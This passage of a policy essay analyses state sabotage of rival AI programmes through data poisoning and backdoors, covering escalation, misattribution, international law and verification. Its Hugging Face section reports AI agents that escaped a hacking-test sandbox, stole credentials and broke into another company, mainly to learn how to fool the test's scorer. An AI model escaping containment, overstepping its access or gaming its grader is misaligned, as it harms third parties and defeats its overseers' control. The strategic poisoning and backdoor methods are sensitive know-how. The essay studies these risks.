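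The critic, Jason Healey, argued in Lawfare that the theory ignored several factors when it concluded that such operations have limited use. An article in War on the Rocks, an American defence magazine, accepts that US Cyber Command has sacrificed speed for control and intensity, but attributes this more to habits inherited from the NSA than to the technology. A reorganised command might therefore hack a datacentre faster, but the timing of a data-poisoning operation would still depend on when a Chinese developer collected its training data.

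### What a delay is worth

The value of sabotage depends heavily on the risk of discovery. Suppose that an operation has a 50 per cent chance of delaying a rival by four months, an average gain of two months. Suppose also that if the rival discovers the operation, it retaliates and sets the attacker's own programme back by six months.

| Chance of discovery | Average gain (months) | Average cost (months) | Net result (months) |
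|---|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 gained |
| One in three | 2 | 2 | None |
| 50 per cent | 2 | 3 | 1 lost |

The operation loses time on average if the chance of discovery exceeds one in three. For other figures, the break-even chance of discovery is the chance of success multiplied by the length of the delay, divided by the time lost to retaliation.

The example favours the saboteur by assuming that the delay lasts even if the rival discovers the operation. If discovery allowed the rival to remove the poison before it did any harm, the break-even chance of discovery would fall to one in four. Domestic competition also lowers the break-even point. If another company in the same country is only two months behind the victim, spoiling the leader's model for four months sets the country back by two at most. The average gain falls to one month, and under the original assumptions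 the operation loses more time than it gains if the chance of discovery exceeds one in six.

A government might value some months more than others. Wildeford and Delaney estimated that China was about six months behind the United States in 2025, so a four-month delay to American developers would have closed two-thirds of that gap. A government that expected its rival's next model to decide the contest might accept an average loss in exchange for a 50% chance of four more months.

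In practice, officials would have to guess every figure in the calculation. They would know least about how much harm retaliation would do, because a rival could target more than the other side's AI programme.

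## Why sabotage could escalate, and evidence that it might not

Sabotage of an AI programme could escalate a conflict if the victim retaliated outside the field of AI, struck early out of fear, or blamed a rival for an accident. Each outcome requires a sequence of events, some of them unlikely. Research on cyber operations between states also offers some evidence against escalation, because victims have rarely responded with force. But most of those operations hit targets that no government considered essential to its survival, and governments may come to see frontier AI as essential.

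### An attack on something vital

Suppose Chinese investigators find corrupted data in the training set of the country's leading model and trace it to an American agency. Leaders in Beijing already believe that whoever first builds human-level AI will be able to dominate everyone else. They conclude that the United States is holding China back while finishing its own system. They decide that waiting is more dangerous than fighting and attack American datacentres or power stations.

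Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list preventive war among the catastrophic risks in *Against racing to AGI*. A state that expects AI to give its rival complete dominance has a reason to fight before that happens. They find this particularly plausible if the rival will not or cannot credibly promise not to use AI to dominate others. Sabotage would make such a promise harder to believe, since the state making it would have just corrupted the other side's model.

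This argument is weakest where it assumes that China's leaders would believe waiting is worse than fighting. A developer that loses one training run can usually start again within months, and China has other developers. Its leaders would have to think that those months would decide the contest and that an attack would improve their position. Iran's leaders cared a great deal about their nuclear programme, but they did not go to war over Stuxnet. Iran was far weaker than its attackers, however, and China could retaliate much more effectively. That makes retaliation more tempting for China, but it also gives the United States more reason to avoid provoking it.

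### Spying that looks like sabotage

A state may break into a rival laboratory's networks just to learn how far its research has got. The political scientist Ben Buchanan calls the resulting problem the cybersecurity dilemma. The intruder wants information for its own protection, but the victim sees someone with the access needed for an attack. The victim then breaks into the intruder's networks to protect itself, which alarms the intruder in turn.

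Hoffman (2021) applied this argument to machine learning in *AI and the Future of Cyber Competition*, a study for CSET, the Georgetown research centre. He deliberately explored a worst case involving AI systems that defend computer networks. To fool such a system reliably, an attacker has to know a good deal about its design and training. The easiest way to learn this may be to enter the developer's network long before any attack, and the attacker could also plant a fault while inside. A developer that discovers the intruder may be unable to tell quickly whether its model is still safe to use.

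Hoffman also saw a defensive reason to break into a rival's networks. Nobody has found a defence that protects a model against every kind of manipulation, so a government may want to know which kind its rival is preparing. An American agency that feared Chinese data poisoning might search China's networks for poisoning methods. Beijing would see American hackers near its AI research and have little reason to believe they were there for defence.

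States have spied on each other's technology companies for decades, and victims have usually responded with expulsions, indictments or more spying. An AI developer can also use checksums to show that an intruder did not alter stored data, though this does not work for the weights of a model still in training. Good records would therefore make espionage less likely to cause a crisis.

### A backdoor that spreads

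An agency might plant a backdoor in a Chinese model to spy on a few companies. If a power company, a hospital and a military contractor then adapted the same model, they could inherit the backdoor. The agency would have compromised systems it never chose to target, some of them perhaps in allied countries.

An ordinary user might set off a backdoor by accident, or hackers from a third country might discover and use it. Hoffman warns that sabotaging the defences of critical infrastructure could backfire catastrophically if someone else exploited the weakness and caused a crisis. The victims would find an American backdoor in the damaged system and could not easily tell that the United States had not ordered the attack.

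A stray fault would be most dangerous in a system connected with nuclear weapons. *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (Acton, 2020) describes how malware could spread by accident from systems that support ordinary military operations to nuclear-related ones. A nuclear-armed state might then wrongly conclude that its deterrent was under attack. A backdoor in a widely used model could reach such a system without spreading by itself, because the victim's own staff would install the model.

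Escalation by this route is unlikely, because the backdoor would have to survive each adaptation, the trigger would have to appear somewhere the attacker did not intend, and the effect would have to be serious. The fixed command in Hu and colleagues' experiments would do nothing in a system that did not let the model run commands. But an attacker who poisons a popular model cannot limit who adopts it, and may not find out who has. A more specific trigger would reduce the danger, but it would also reduce the access the agency wanted.

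### Striking before it is too late

A government that fears losing something to an attack may use it early. In nuclear strategy, this pressure applies to missiles that an enemy could destroy on the ground. Acton points out that fear of cyberattacks on nuclear forces can create the same pressure, whether or not such attacks would work.

The comparison with AI is imperfect because a half-trained model cannot be fired like a weapon. A government that expected sabotage could rush its model into service before testing was complete, which would be reckless but not an act of war. It could instead use other weapons to disable the rival's datacentres first, but that would make sense only if it thought the rival could do lasting damage and an early strike would prevent it. A strike would not remove any poison already in the government's own training data.

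The saboteur may be under more pressure to act than the victim. A backdoor lasts only as long as the model that contains it, and developers replace their models often. If a crisis began a week before the victim was due to switch models, the saboteur would have to use the backdoor that week or lose it. Hoffman expects the same pressure with attacks designed for one configuration of a defensive system, since any change to the system could make them useless.

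Some proposals for stability could add to these pressures. *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to slow AI development, suggests placing Chinese datacentres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where each side could destroy the other's. In the newsletter article *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that exposed datacentres would invite seizure or sabotage, and that a false alarm could lead to their rapid destruction. Nuclear deterrence relies on forces that can survive a first strike, whereas these datacentres would be valuable and easy to hit. The same objection applies to MAIM, under which states would also leave their projects vulnerable.

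### Accidents that look like attacks

Training runs fail for many innocent reasons, including faulty chips, software bugs and bad data. A government that suspects sabotage has to decide what one more failure tells it. Suppose that 20 per cent of ordinary runs fail and that 50 per cent of sabotaged runs do. These are invented figures, but the arithmetic works in the same way for others. If p is the government's suspicion before the run, the probability of sabotage after a failure is:

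P = (0.5 × p) / (0.5 × p + 0.2 × (1 − p))

If a government initially puts the chance of sabotage at 5 per cent, a failure raises its estimate only to about 12 per cent. The same failure, with the same technical evidence, would raise the estimate to about 63 per cent if the government had recently caught its rival poisoning a dataset and therefore started at 40 per cent.

| Suspicion beforehand | After one failed run | After two failed runs | After one successful run |
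|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 12 per cent | 25 per cent | 3 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 38 per cent | 61 per cent | 14 per cent |
| 40 per cent | 63 per cent | 81 per cent | 29 per cent |

The column for two failures assumes that they had separate causes, but one undiscovered bug can ruin both runs, and a government that overlooked this would become too suspicious. A government prepared to retaliate as soon as sabotage seemed more likely than not would do so after a single failure if it had initially put the probability of sabotage above about 29 per cent.

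If a country's developers carried out ten large training runs in a year, and each had a 20 per cent chance of failing without any sabotage, the chance of at least one such failure would be about 89 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues count the unpredictability of training as an advantage to a saboteur, because it helps to hide an attack. It also means that a saboteur that has been caught once can expect to be blamed for failures it did not cause.

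An investigation would help, though perhaps only modestly. Suppose investigators find proof in half of all genuine cases of sabotage and never find it where there was none. If they examine the failed run and find nothing, a suspicion of 63 per cent falls to about 45 per cent. The accused state cannot do much to lower it further, because a guilty government would also deny responsibility. If the accused government is innocent and the state whose run failed retaliates anyway, the accused government sees an unprovoked attack, and both sides have a sincere grievance.

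The calculation applies to degradation, because a backdoor that works as intended does not cause a failed run for the victim to misread. The equivalent mistake would be to take a model's ordinary flaws for a planted backdoor, as could have happened with the insecure code CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek's R1.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets that developers around the world download, suffered a serious attack. Nobody knew at first who was behind it, including the company responsible for the attack. *Security incident disclosure* (2026), which Hugging Face published on 16 July, reported that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. A malicious dataset had made one of its machines run the intruder's code, and the intruder had then stolen credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend.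 Hugging Face did not know which model had powered the attack. It informed the police and did not publicly accuse anyone, as Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) noted on 20 July.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face on 17 July, as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, dates this contact to 16 July. On 19 July one of OpenAI's monitoring tools flagged activity in OpenAI's own systems. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials it had found. Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them, and Willison writes that this was how OpenAI realised its own agents were the intruders. OpenAI disclosed this publicly on 21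 July.

The agents had been taking a test of hacking ability called ExploitGym, and they escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI said at first that they were trying to get the test's solutions. Five weeks later, according to Forlini, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported a different motive. They found that the agents could already produce answers without solving the problems properly, and had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. It therefore took much longer to establish why the attack had happened than who was behind it.

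A government that feared sabotage could easily have misread the early evidence. The intruder used stolen credentials and unknown flaws, hid its real activity among decoys, and entered through a dataset at a company that supplies data to much of the AI industry. Tom's Hardware reports that Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, saw it browse cybersecurity datasets but nothing that a human attacker could sell. This would also fit a foreign intelligence service preparing to poison models. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models or datasets, but such a government might have wanted to check for itself.

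It would also have learned little by asking OpenAI or the US government. For a week after the attack, anyone at OpenAI who denied involvement would have been wrong but sincere, and the US government presumably knew no more. There were other such cases. The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that an independent researcher later traced similar activity back to 13 May, when the agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and apparently tested the site for ways in. In another incident, at the software repository RubyGems, OpenAI's staff reportedly learned of their AI's role only after an outside group had discovered it.

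If the agents had entered a Chinese laboratory instead, Beijing could have correctly traced the attack to an American company but wrongly concluded that it was American policy. Agents can attack on their own initiative, whereas most analysts of attribution assume that somebody ordered the operation. A hotline call would not help if the government at the other end did not know what had happened.

The incident also gives some reason to think that sabotage might not escalate. Hugging Face contained and investigated the attack without retaliating. Its chief executive accepted that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. But the two companies were on good terms, and the source of the attack remained unknown for only five days after the disclosure because OpenAI investigated itself and confessed. A state saboteur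 would do neither, and a rival government might not have believed OpenAI's explanation.

### Surveys and wargames

Several experiments suggest that people respond more calmly to cyberattacks than these scenarios assume. The political scientists Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider gave Americans accounts of an attack on their country, varying whether the attacker used cyber, conventional or nuclear means. Respondents were less willing to support retaliation by force after a cyberattack, even when they judged the harm to be comparable. They seem to have treated the means of attack itself as a threshold. But Kreps and Schneider surveyed members of the public, and officials who have secret intelligence and face a rival might answer differently.

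Professionals took part in some of the wargames. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran a crisis game with 580 players. Some groups had a secret means of attacking the enemy's nuclear command systems, some had a weakness in their own, and others had both or neither. Schneider and colleagues found that fear of a hidden weakness created no immediate incentive to strike first. They were more concerned about players who trusted their own cyber weapon too much and planned more aggressive attacks because of it.

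That result weakens the argument that a victim would strike early merely because its models might contain a backdoor. But it also suggests that a state which believed it had a working backdoor in its rival's models might take greater risks in a crisis. That confidence would be hard to justify, because the state could not test the backdoor on the rival's real systems without risking its discovery.

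For *What do we know about cyber escalation* (Atlantic Council, 2019), Benjamin Jensen and Brandon Valeriano studied how people choose between cyber and other responses in a military crisis. When participants had many options, they more often than not used cyber operations to calm the crisis, because a hack let them respond to a provocation without using force. This finding shows how people use their own cyber weapons, not how they react when someone has damaged a programme they consider vital.

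*Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games that CSIS, an American think tank, ran in early 2023 for players with at least ten years' experience in national security. CSIS randomly varied what the players knew about how far a rival great power had built AI into its security forces, and this had no observable effect on their strategy. The result is evidence against the idea that a rival's progress in AI is alarming enough by itself to cause rash decisions. But the players were thinking about AI as a military tool, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and nobody had sabotaged them. Players who believed that the rival was about to build superintelligence might well have behaved differently.

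Players in David Abecassis's exercises sabotaged AI projects, but the exercises are weak evidence about escalation because players lose nothing if a simulated war breaks out.

Games between language models are easy to repeat thousands of times, but they are poor evidence about what human leaders would do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises one such experiment from 2024, in which five models played national leaders. All five tended to escalate at the beginning, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear options, though peaceful actions were more common. These results are a reason not to let models advise a government in a crisis. In a crisis over sabotage, someone might also have tampered with the advising model.

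### What states have done after cyberattacks

Records of real incidents don't depend on imagined scenarios. Valeriano, Jensen and Ryan Maness have compiled data on cyber operations between rival states. In a paper for the Cato Institute, Valeriano and Jensen found few attacks in the data for 2000 to 2016 that aimed at a dramatic or decisive effect. They concluded that attacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. Victims that did respond mostly did so at a similar level of severity.

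The record of past cyber operations is the best evidence against assuming too readily that sabotage would escalate, and it includes operations that did real damage, such as Stuxnet. One limitation is that a record of this size can hide a small risk. If 300 incidents had passed without one leading to war, the true risk could still be as high as 1 per cent per incident (the 95 per cent upper confidence limit). That might be acceptable for a single operation, but a campaign of 50 operations at that risk would have about a 40 per cent chance of causing at least one war.

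Governments also presumably avoided the operations they considered most likely to provoke a war, so the record is better evidence of how victims respond to cautious attacks than of how they would respond to bold ones. An attempt to ruin a rival's most important AI project would probably be bolder than most recorded cases.

Jason Healey and Robert Jervis dispute that the past is a reliable guide. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020), they argue that the effect of cyber operations depends on the political situation. In calm periods, the operations can ease tensions by giving states a way to act without fighting. In a severe crisis, they can hasten war because each side believes that surprise and moving first bring a large advantage. According to Hoffman, Healey and Jervis also argue that cyber competition has intensified steadily over three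 decades as operations have grown in scope and scale, and that the forces containing it may not last.

### How secrecy can restrain rivals

Secrecy is a danger in the scenarios above because it creates suspicion, but the political scientist Austin Carson argued in *Secret Wars* (2018) that it can also help rivals keep a war limited. During the Korean War, Soviet pilots secretly fought American aircraft. American intelligence found out, but Washington also kept the fighting secret because publicity might have created domestic pressure to attack the Soviet Union.

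Lonergan and Lonergan, in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace*, make a similar argument about cyber operations. Secrecy and deniability give leaders time to calm down and decide on a response. Governments are also reluctant to waste access to foreign networks on an attack, because that access is valuable for intelligence. An earlier article by the same two, which Hoffman cites, adds that a state cannot produce a cyber weapon on demand, so it is hard to retaliate with one immediately.

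This suggests that a victim of AI sabotage might prefer to deal with it quietly. Suppose Beijing found that the United States had poisoned a Chinese model. It could remove the poison and warn Washington privately, avoiding both public humiliation and demands for revenge. American officials would also have strong reasons to stay silent.

The comparison with Korea has an important weakness. Both governments knew about the fighting they were concealing, so each could respond to the other's restraint. A victim that has not discovered the poisoning cannot choose restraint. The situation Carson describes would arise only after the victim had found the operation and identified who was behind it. Until then, the victim could mistake accidents for attacks.

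Secrets about AI may also be harder to keep than secrets about pilots. Private companies own the models, and outsiders study them. Security companies exposed fast16, an ordinary user drew attention to the hidden code in Claude Code, and an independent researcher in Germany found the May activity at Hugging Face. If a company or a researcher published evidence of foreign sabotage, the victim's government could no longer stay silent about it.

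### What carries over to AI

The reasons for restraint in ordinary cyber conflict apply better to some methods of AI sabotage than to others. The table's right-hand column is an assessment based on the experiments and cases described earlier.

| Source of restraint | How far it applies to AI sabotage |
|---|---|
| The damage is limited, and the victim can repair it | It applies to one spoiled training run, unless the victim thinks a few months will decide the race |
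| Secrecy gives leaders time | It applies while only the two governments know |
| Access is worth more for spying | It applies to an insider, but posting poisoned web pages gives up no intelligence |
| Retaliation in kind takes a long time to prepare | It applies to poisoned data, but the victim could retaliate by other means |

The greatest uncertainty is how important leaders think the target is. Lonergan and Lonergan accept that cyber operations could cause unintended escalation under a narrow set of conditions, mainly when they threaten the systems that control nuclear weapons. If leaders came to see a frontier AI project as equally important to national survival, sabotaging it might be another exception. Neither government currently acts as though it is. Their 2026 dispute over distillation and backdoors did not go beyond warnings and economic measures.

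Even for nuclear systems, *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, 2026) finds contradictory assumptions throughout the literature about whether connections between military networks make rivals more careful or create new paths to accidental war. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises* notes that no one has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. It advises policymakers not to count on such operations to defuse a confrontation over Taiwan.

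The timing of a discovery may matter as much as the sabotage itself, and the saboteur has little control over it. If China found an American backdoor when relations were calm, the evidence suggests that it would probably protest, retaliate in a limited way and strengthen its security. If it found the same backdoor during a confrontation over Taiwan, it might see the backdoor as preparation for an imminent attack, even if the Americans had planted it long before.

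## What international law says

International law does not prohibit sabotaging a rival's AI programme as such. Whether an operation is lawful depends on how much harm it does and what the saboteur wants from the victim. Some governments would also consider whether anyone had entered a computer on the victim's territory. Secretly poisoning a dataset would probably fall outside the strictest prohibitions, because it injures no one directly and involves no demand.

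Suppose an American agency breaks into a server in Shanghai in peacetime and alters a dataset that a Chinese company uses to train a civilian model. The model turns out worse than planned and the company loses three months, but no one is hurt and no equipment breaks. Corn and Jensen (2023) analysed much the same case in *“Attacking” Big Data*, and summarised their argument for the Lieber Institute, a centre for the law of war at West Point, the US military academy.

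### Use of force and armed attack

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids states from threatening or using force against each other. The exceptions are consent, authorisation by the Security Council, and self-defence. Lawyers usually judge a cyber operation by comparing its effects with those of a physical attack, so opening a dam by computer could count as force, but corrupting a spreadsheet would not.

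Corrupting the dataset falls well short of a use of force. Corn and Jensen think data poisoning is unlikely to qualify, though they accept that other cyber sabotage might. They note that many people consider Stuxnet a use of force, but that no state has claimed it was. The answer could change if the agency poisoned a model it expected to control hospital equipment, and patients died. But those deaths might come months after the break-in, and lawyers would argue about whether the agency could have foreseen them.

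A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that only the gravest uses of force count as armed attacks, but the US government holds that any unlawful use of force can justify self-defence. If the poisoning was not a use of force, then under either view China could not lawfully bomb an American datacentre in response.

The United States could not justify poisoning China's AI training data as self-defence. Corn and Jensen consider China's development of AI extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack. This is also a problem for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a strategy whose threats include physical strikes on datacentres. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter covers threats as well as uses of force, so a government that publicly threatened such a strike might break the Charter even if it never carried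 it out. Supporters of the strategy could reply that by the time an attack is imminent, the rival may already have won, but few governments accept such a broad right of self-defence.

### Coercion and prohibited intervention

The rule against intervention covers some operations that involve no force. An act breaks this rule if it coerces another state in a matter that state may decide for itself, such as its political system or economic policy.

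According to Corn and Jensen, whether poisoning is coercive depends on the intended outcome. Neither the kind of data nor the act of corrupting it settles the question. The operation may be coercive if the United States means to dictate China's actions or deprive it of a protected prerogative. They would also consider where the data came from and how much it mattered to China's AI development. They stress that lawyers have few, if any, past cases of coercive cyber intervention to compare it with.

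Two operations that do the same damage can therefore differ in law. If the agency only wants to give American developers three more months, it asks nothing of China and would prefer China not to notice. If it tells Beijing that training runs will keep failing until China accepts limits on AI, it is using the damage to force a policy decision, and the operation is much more likely to be unlawful. Compellence requires such a demand, so sabotage for that purpose can hardly avoid being in a weaker legal position than sabotage carried out in silence.

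An operation may still be unlawful even if the state behind it stays silent. Some governments, including Britain's, say that an act can also coerce by depriving a state of control over something it is free to decide. China publicly aims to lead the world in AI by 2030. Sabotaging one company's model would hardly deprive China of control over that policy, but a long campaign against all its leading developers might.

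### Whether sovereignty is a rule

Breaking into a server in Shanghai might violate China's sovereignty even without force or coercion, but governments disagree about whether that would make it illegal. Some treat sovereignty as a rule that a foreign agency can break by interfering with computers on another state's territory. Others see it as a principle that underlies rules such as non-intervention but prohibits nothing by itself. Lahmann (2021) describes how groups of states use different conceptions of sovereignty in this debate at the United Nations.

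The disagreement divides allies too. In 2018 the British government said it was not persuaded that a specific rule of sovereignty existed for cyber operations beyond the ban on intervention. France took the opposite view in 2019, saying that a foreign state's cyberattack on French computer systems could breach its sovereignty. The Pentagon's chief lawyer took a position close to Britain's in 2020. The Chinese government's *China's Views on the Application of the Principle of Sovereignty in Cyberspace* says that sovereign equality covers every aspect of relations between states, including cyberspace. Beijing would presumably call the break-in a violation.

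A 2021 United Nations report by government experts from countries including the United States and China affirms that sovereignty and the "norms and principles that flow from sovereignty" apply to what states do online. Both sides can accept that wording without changing their positions.

In their shorter article, Corn and Jensen go straight from discussing the rule against intervention to concluding that international law would not otherwise bar a carefully designed operation. That conclusion follows only if sovereignty is not a separate rule, a disputed position that Corn had defended in 2017.

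The method of poisoning also matters. If the agency posted poisoned pages on the open web, the Chinese company's own crawler would collect them, so the agency would not enter any Chinese computer. Chinese developers also download datasets from servers in other countries. An American agency that altered such a dataset on an American server might break American law, but its action would be hard to describe as an intrusion on Chinese territory.

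### Countermeasures and necessity

A countermeasure is an otherwise illegal act that a state may take to make another state stop a wrongful act against it. Under rules that the UN's International Law Commission drew up in 2001, countermeasures cannot involve force and must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible. The injured state must normally ask the wrongdoer to stop before taking them.

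The United States would struggle to justify the corrupted dataset in this way, because it would need to show that China had wronged it first. Corn and Jensen conclude that in most cases AI research does not amount to unlawful intervention. Large-scale distillation would not be enough either, because a company that breaks another company's terms of service does not thereby put its government in breach of international law. Secret poisoning is also poorly suited to making a government stop anything, and its effects may be irreversible.

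If the original operation was unlawful, China could take countermeasures once it discovered the poisoned data, but it would first have to show that the US government was responsible. The 2021 UN report cautions that tracing an operation to a state's territory may not be enough.

Corn and Jensen also consider necessity, a defence for an otherwise unlawful act that is the only way to protect an essential interest from grave and imminent danger. A government might plead it if it believed that a rival was about to lose control of a superintelligent system. To succeed, it would have to show that the danger was real and imminent, and that neither negotiation nor any other lawful course could have averted it.

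Corn and Jensen compare cyber sabotage to espionage and argue that no general rule of international law prohibits either. They write that they are "not advocating" such operations. Their legal case is strongest for "carefully crafted precision tools", but the experiments on poisoned pretraining data suggest that poisoning is seldom precise.

### The case for covert poisoning under American law

*Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025), an essay on the Lieber Institute's blog, Articles of War, goes further and recommends that the United States poison the data behind adversaries' military AI, such as systems for reconnaissance and targeting. It names China and Russia as adversaries. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

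Conti relies on Title 50 of the US Code, which defines covert action as operations to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without acknowledging the American role. The president must approve such operations in a formal finding and notify Congress. Conti argues that poisoning fits this definition and that agencies could do it in peacetime to prepare for a possible war. He thinks using a compromised engineer inside the adversary's programme would be the method most likely to succeed, but also the most difficult and risky.

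Conti says corrupted images might make an adversary's software more likely to misidentify American vehicles, but would not ensure it. The adversary might also go on using a damaged system. Conti would still see a benefit if the adversary's commanders lost confidence in the software and fell back on slower human judgement.

Conti uses the principles of the law of armed conflict as a guide, although he accepts that they do not bind a state in peacetime. The agency would poison only systems with a military purpose, to respect the distinction between military and civilian targets. It would use triggers that work only in defined military situations, to keep civilian harm proportionate. The civilian dataset in Shanghai would not be a proper target by these standards.

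Even if Conti is right about Title 50, that would show only that American officials had authority under American law. The covert-action statute forbids the president to approve actions that violate the Constitution or an American statute, but not actions that violate international law.

### Civilian spillover

Samuel White, a legal researcher at the National University of Singapore, doubts that poisoned data would stay inside a military system. In Articles of War's *Year Ahead 2026* (2026), he contrasts data poisoning with contaminating an armoured vehicle's petrol, which has few consequences for civilians. Developers mix and reuse datasets for civilian and military purposes, and may never be able to remove the poison completely. For example, satellite images altered to confuse a targeting system might also be used to train software that maps floods.

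White argues that humanitarian law can deal with data poisoning fairly well once a war has begun. Poisoning that could reasonably be expected to cause injury or damage may count as an attack, even if the harm is delayed. But states would mostly poison data before a war, when humanitarian law does not apply, and it would not cover the earlier act even if the harm occurred during a later war. Human rights law is of limited help, partly because it is hard to apply to what a state does abroad.

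White suggests filling the gap with the Martens Clause, an 1899 provision that protects people under humanitarian principles in cases that treaties do not cover. He acknowledges that the standard view limits the clause to armed conflict, and that a broader reading would not produce precise rules. His proposal is therefore an argument for restraint, and a government that wanted to poison data could reject it without breaking settled law.

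The law is also unclear in wartime. If poisoned software makes a drone mistake a bus for a tank, the side that launched the drone and the side that corrupted the software might each blame the other. Kwik (2024), in *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?*, finds it ambiguous which side bears the legal duties when someone deceives a military AI system. Conti concedes that an adversary could hold the United States responsible for civilian deaths if it found evidence of interference.

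### Voluntary norms and China's position on backdoors

The UN's voluntary norms address hidden tampering more directly than the binding rules do. In 2015 a group of government experts agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave online, including that they should protect the integrity of supply chains and prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". The 2021 United Nations report names backdoors as an example and suggests that states prohibit suppliers and others from introducing them. A later working group, open to all member states, reaffirmed the norm by consensus in the United Nations' *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (2025). In the same report, states also stressed that AI systems and their training data need to be secure.

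A model backdoor fits the supply chain norm's description of a harmful hidden function well. Poisoned data that only degrades a model adds no hidden function, but it still damages supply chain integrity. The norm mainly covers what states should do to keep products safe, and does not clearly prohibit a state from corrupting a dataset abroad.

A separate norm covers a state's own attacks, but only those that intentionally damage or impair critical infrastructure in breach of international law. Each state decides which infrastructure it considers critical, so China could include its AI datacentres, but doing so would not make an otherwise lawful operation against them illegal.

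Diplomats do not always distinguish these norms from binding law, according to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute. The 2025 report states that the norms are not meant to prohibit anything international law allows. UNIDIR reports that discussions will continue in a permanent forum called the Global Mechanism. No treaty yet protects AI training from interference.

China proposed its own standard, the Global Data Security Initiative, in September 2020. DigiChina's *Translation* of the announcement includes a commitment that technology companies should not use backdoors in their products or services to obtain users' data illegally. This would apply to a Chinese company that hid such a backdoor in a model it exported, but it does not clearly apply to an intelligence agency that corrupts someone else's dataset.

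The position also suits China's industrial policy. Chinascope's *China’s Security Ministry Warns of Foreign-Made Tech ‘Backdoors’* reports that China's Ministry of State Security has alleged that foreign-made chips and software contain backdoors and has urged sensitive organisations to use Chinese alternatives. But because of its public commitment, Beijing would be embarrassed if investigators traced a hidden fault in a Chinese model to China's own agencies.

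### Why a lawful operation could still escalate

Chinese leaders who discovered the corrupted dataset would not have to accept an American lawyer's view of it. That view depends heavily on the agency's purpose, but the leaders would see only altered files. Even if the agency had wanted only a three-month delay, they might suspect it was preparing for war.

They could also retaliate without proving that the United States had broken any rule. International law allows unfriendly but legal responses, such as expelling diplomats or withdrawing from voluntary talks, at any time. China threatened "countermeasures" in response to the American advisory on distillation, according to National Law Review's translation of its statement. It was using the word in its political sense and did not wait for a court ruling.

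China could also use the argument that poisoning is lawful. If an American agency may corrupt a civilian dataset in Shanghai, the United States would have little legal ground to object if a Chinese agency did the same in California. Conti warns that the United States is particularly vulnerable to poisoning because its military and related systems rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data.

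A government that considered the damage intolerable might call the sabotage an attack and respond with force, regardless of what most lawyers thought. Governments can also respond less strongly than the law might permit, as Iran's silence on the legal status of Stuxnet suggests. The legal category would matter more if the victim wanted other countries to join in sanctions or support a military response, because their governments would want to know which rule the saboteur had broken.

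## What sabotage would do to later agreements

A government that sabotages a rival's AI programme may later want that rival to sign an agreement limiting dangerous AI development. The sabotage would probably make such an agreement harder to reach and to keep, because the victim would have good reason to distrust the inspections that the agreement would require. But it need not rule an agreement out, since Iran signed a nuclear deal five years after Stuxnet was discovered.

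### Why the victim would distrust inspections

Neither the United States nor China is likely to restrict its AI developers on the other's word alone, since a country that kept its promise while the other cheated would fall behind. AI Frontiers' *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* calls this the assurance dilemma. Vice President JD Vance said in an interview that he did not know whether the United States would consider a pause, partly because China might carry on.

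A saboteur could exploit all the measures that an agreement would need. To check compliance, inspectors would visit datacentres and monitoring devices would record what the chips were doing. Each government would also have to admit accidents early, so that the other did not mistake a runaway AI agent for an attack.

| What the agreement needs | Its honest purpose | How a saboteur could use it |
|---|---|---|
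| Inspection of datacentres and training records | To confirm that nobody is training a banned model | To learn which data and filters a developer uses |
| Monitoring devices on the chips | To measure how much computing a developer does | To carry malware, or to shut the chips down |
| Early admission of accidents | To prevent a false alarm | To find out whether the sabotage worked |

Someone who poisons training data seldom learns what effect it had. If an American agency had planted a fault in a Chinese model, and Chinese officials told Washington that the model had started to produce gibberish, their report would confirm that the operation had succeeded. A government that suspected such sabotage would report its accidents late or not at all, and would be slower to believe the other side's account of an accident.

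Even governments that have never been sabotaged worry about foreign inspectors. After sabotage, the security officials who have to approve each visit could point to a real case, and a negotiator who wanted to let inspectors in would have trouble answering their objections.

Sabotage would damage a later agreement only once it was discovered, but that could happen years after the agreement began. The victim of a backdoor planted before the talks would then wonder whether the other side had negotiated in good faith. A saboteur that wants a lasting agreement therefore has to decide whether to confess.

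### A confession that nobody can check

Suppose the United States admits to planting three backdoors in Chinese models and hands over the triggers. Chinese engineers confirm that all three work, then retrain the models. They still don't know whether there was a fourth, and the Americans can't prove there wasn't. The confession may even increase Chinese suspicion, because it shows that the United States was able and willing to plant backdoors.

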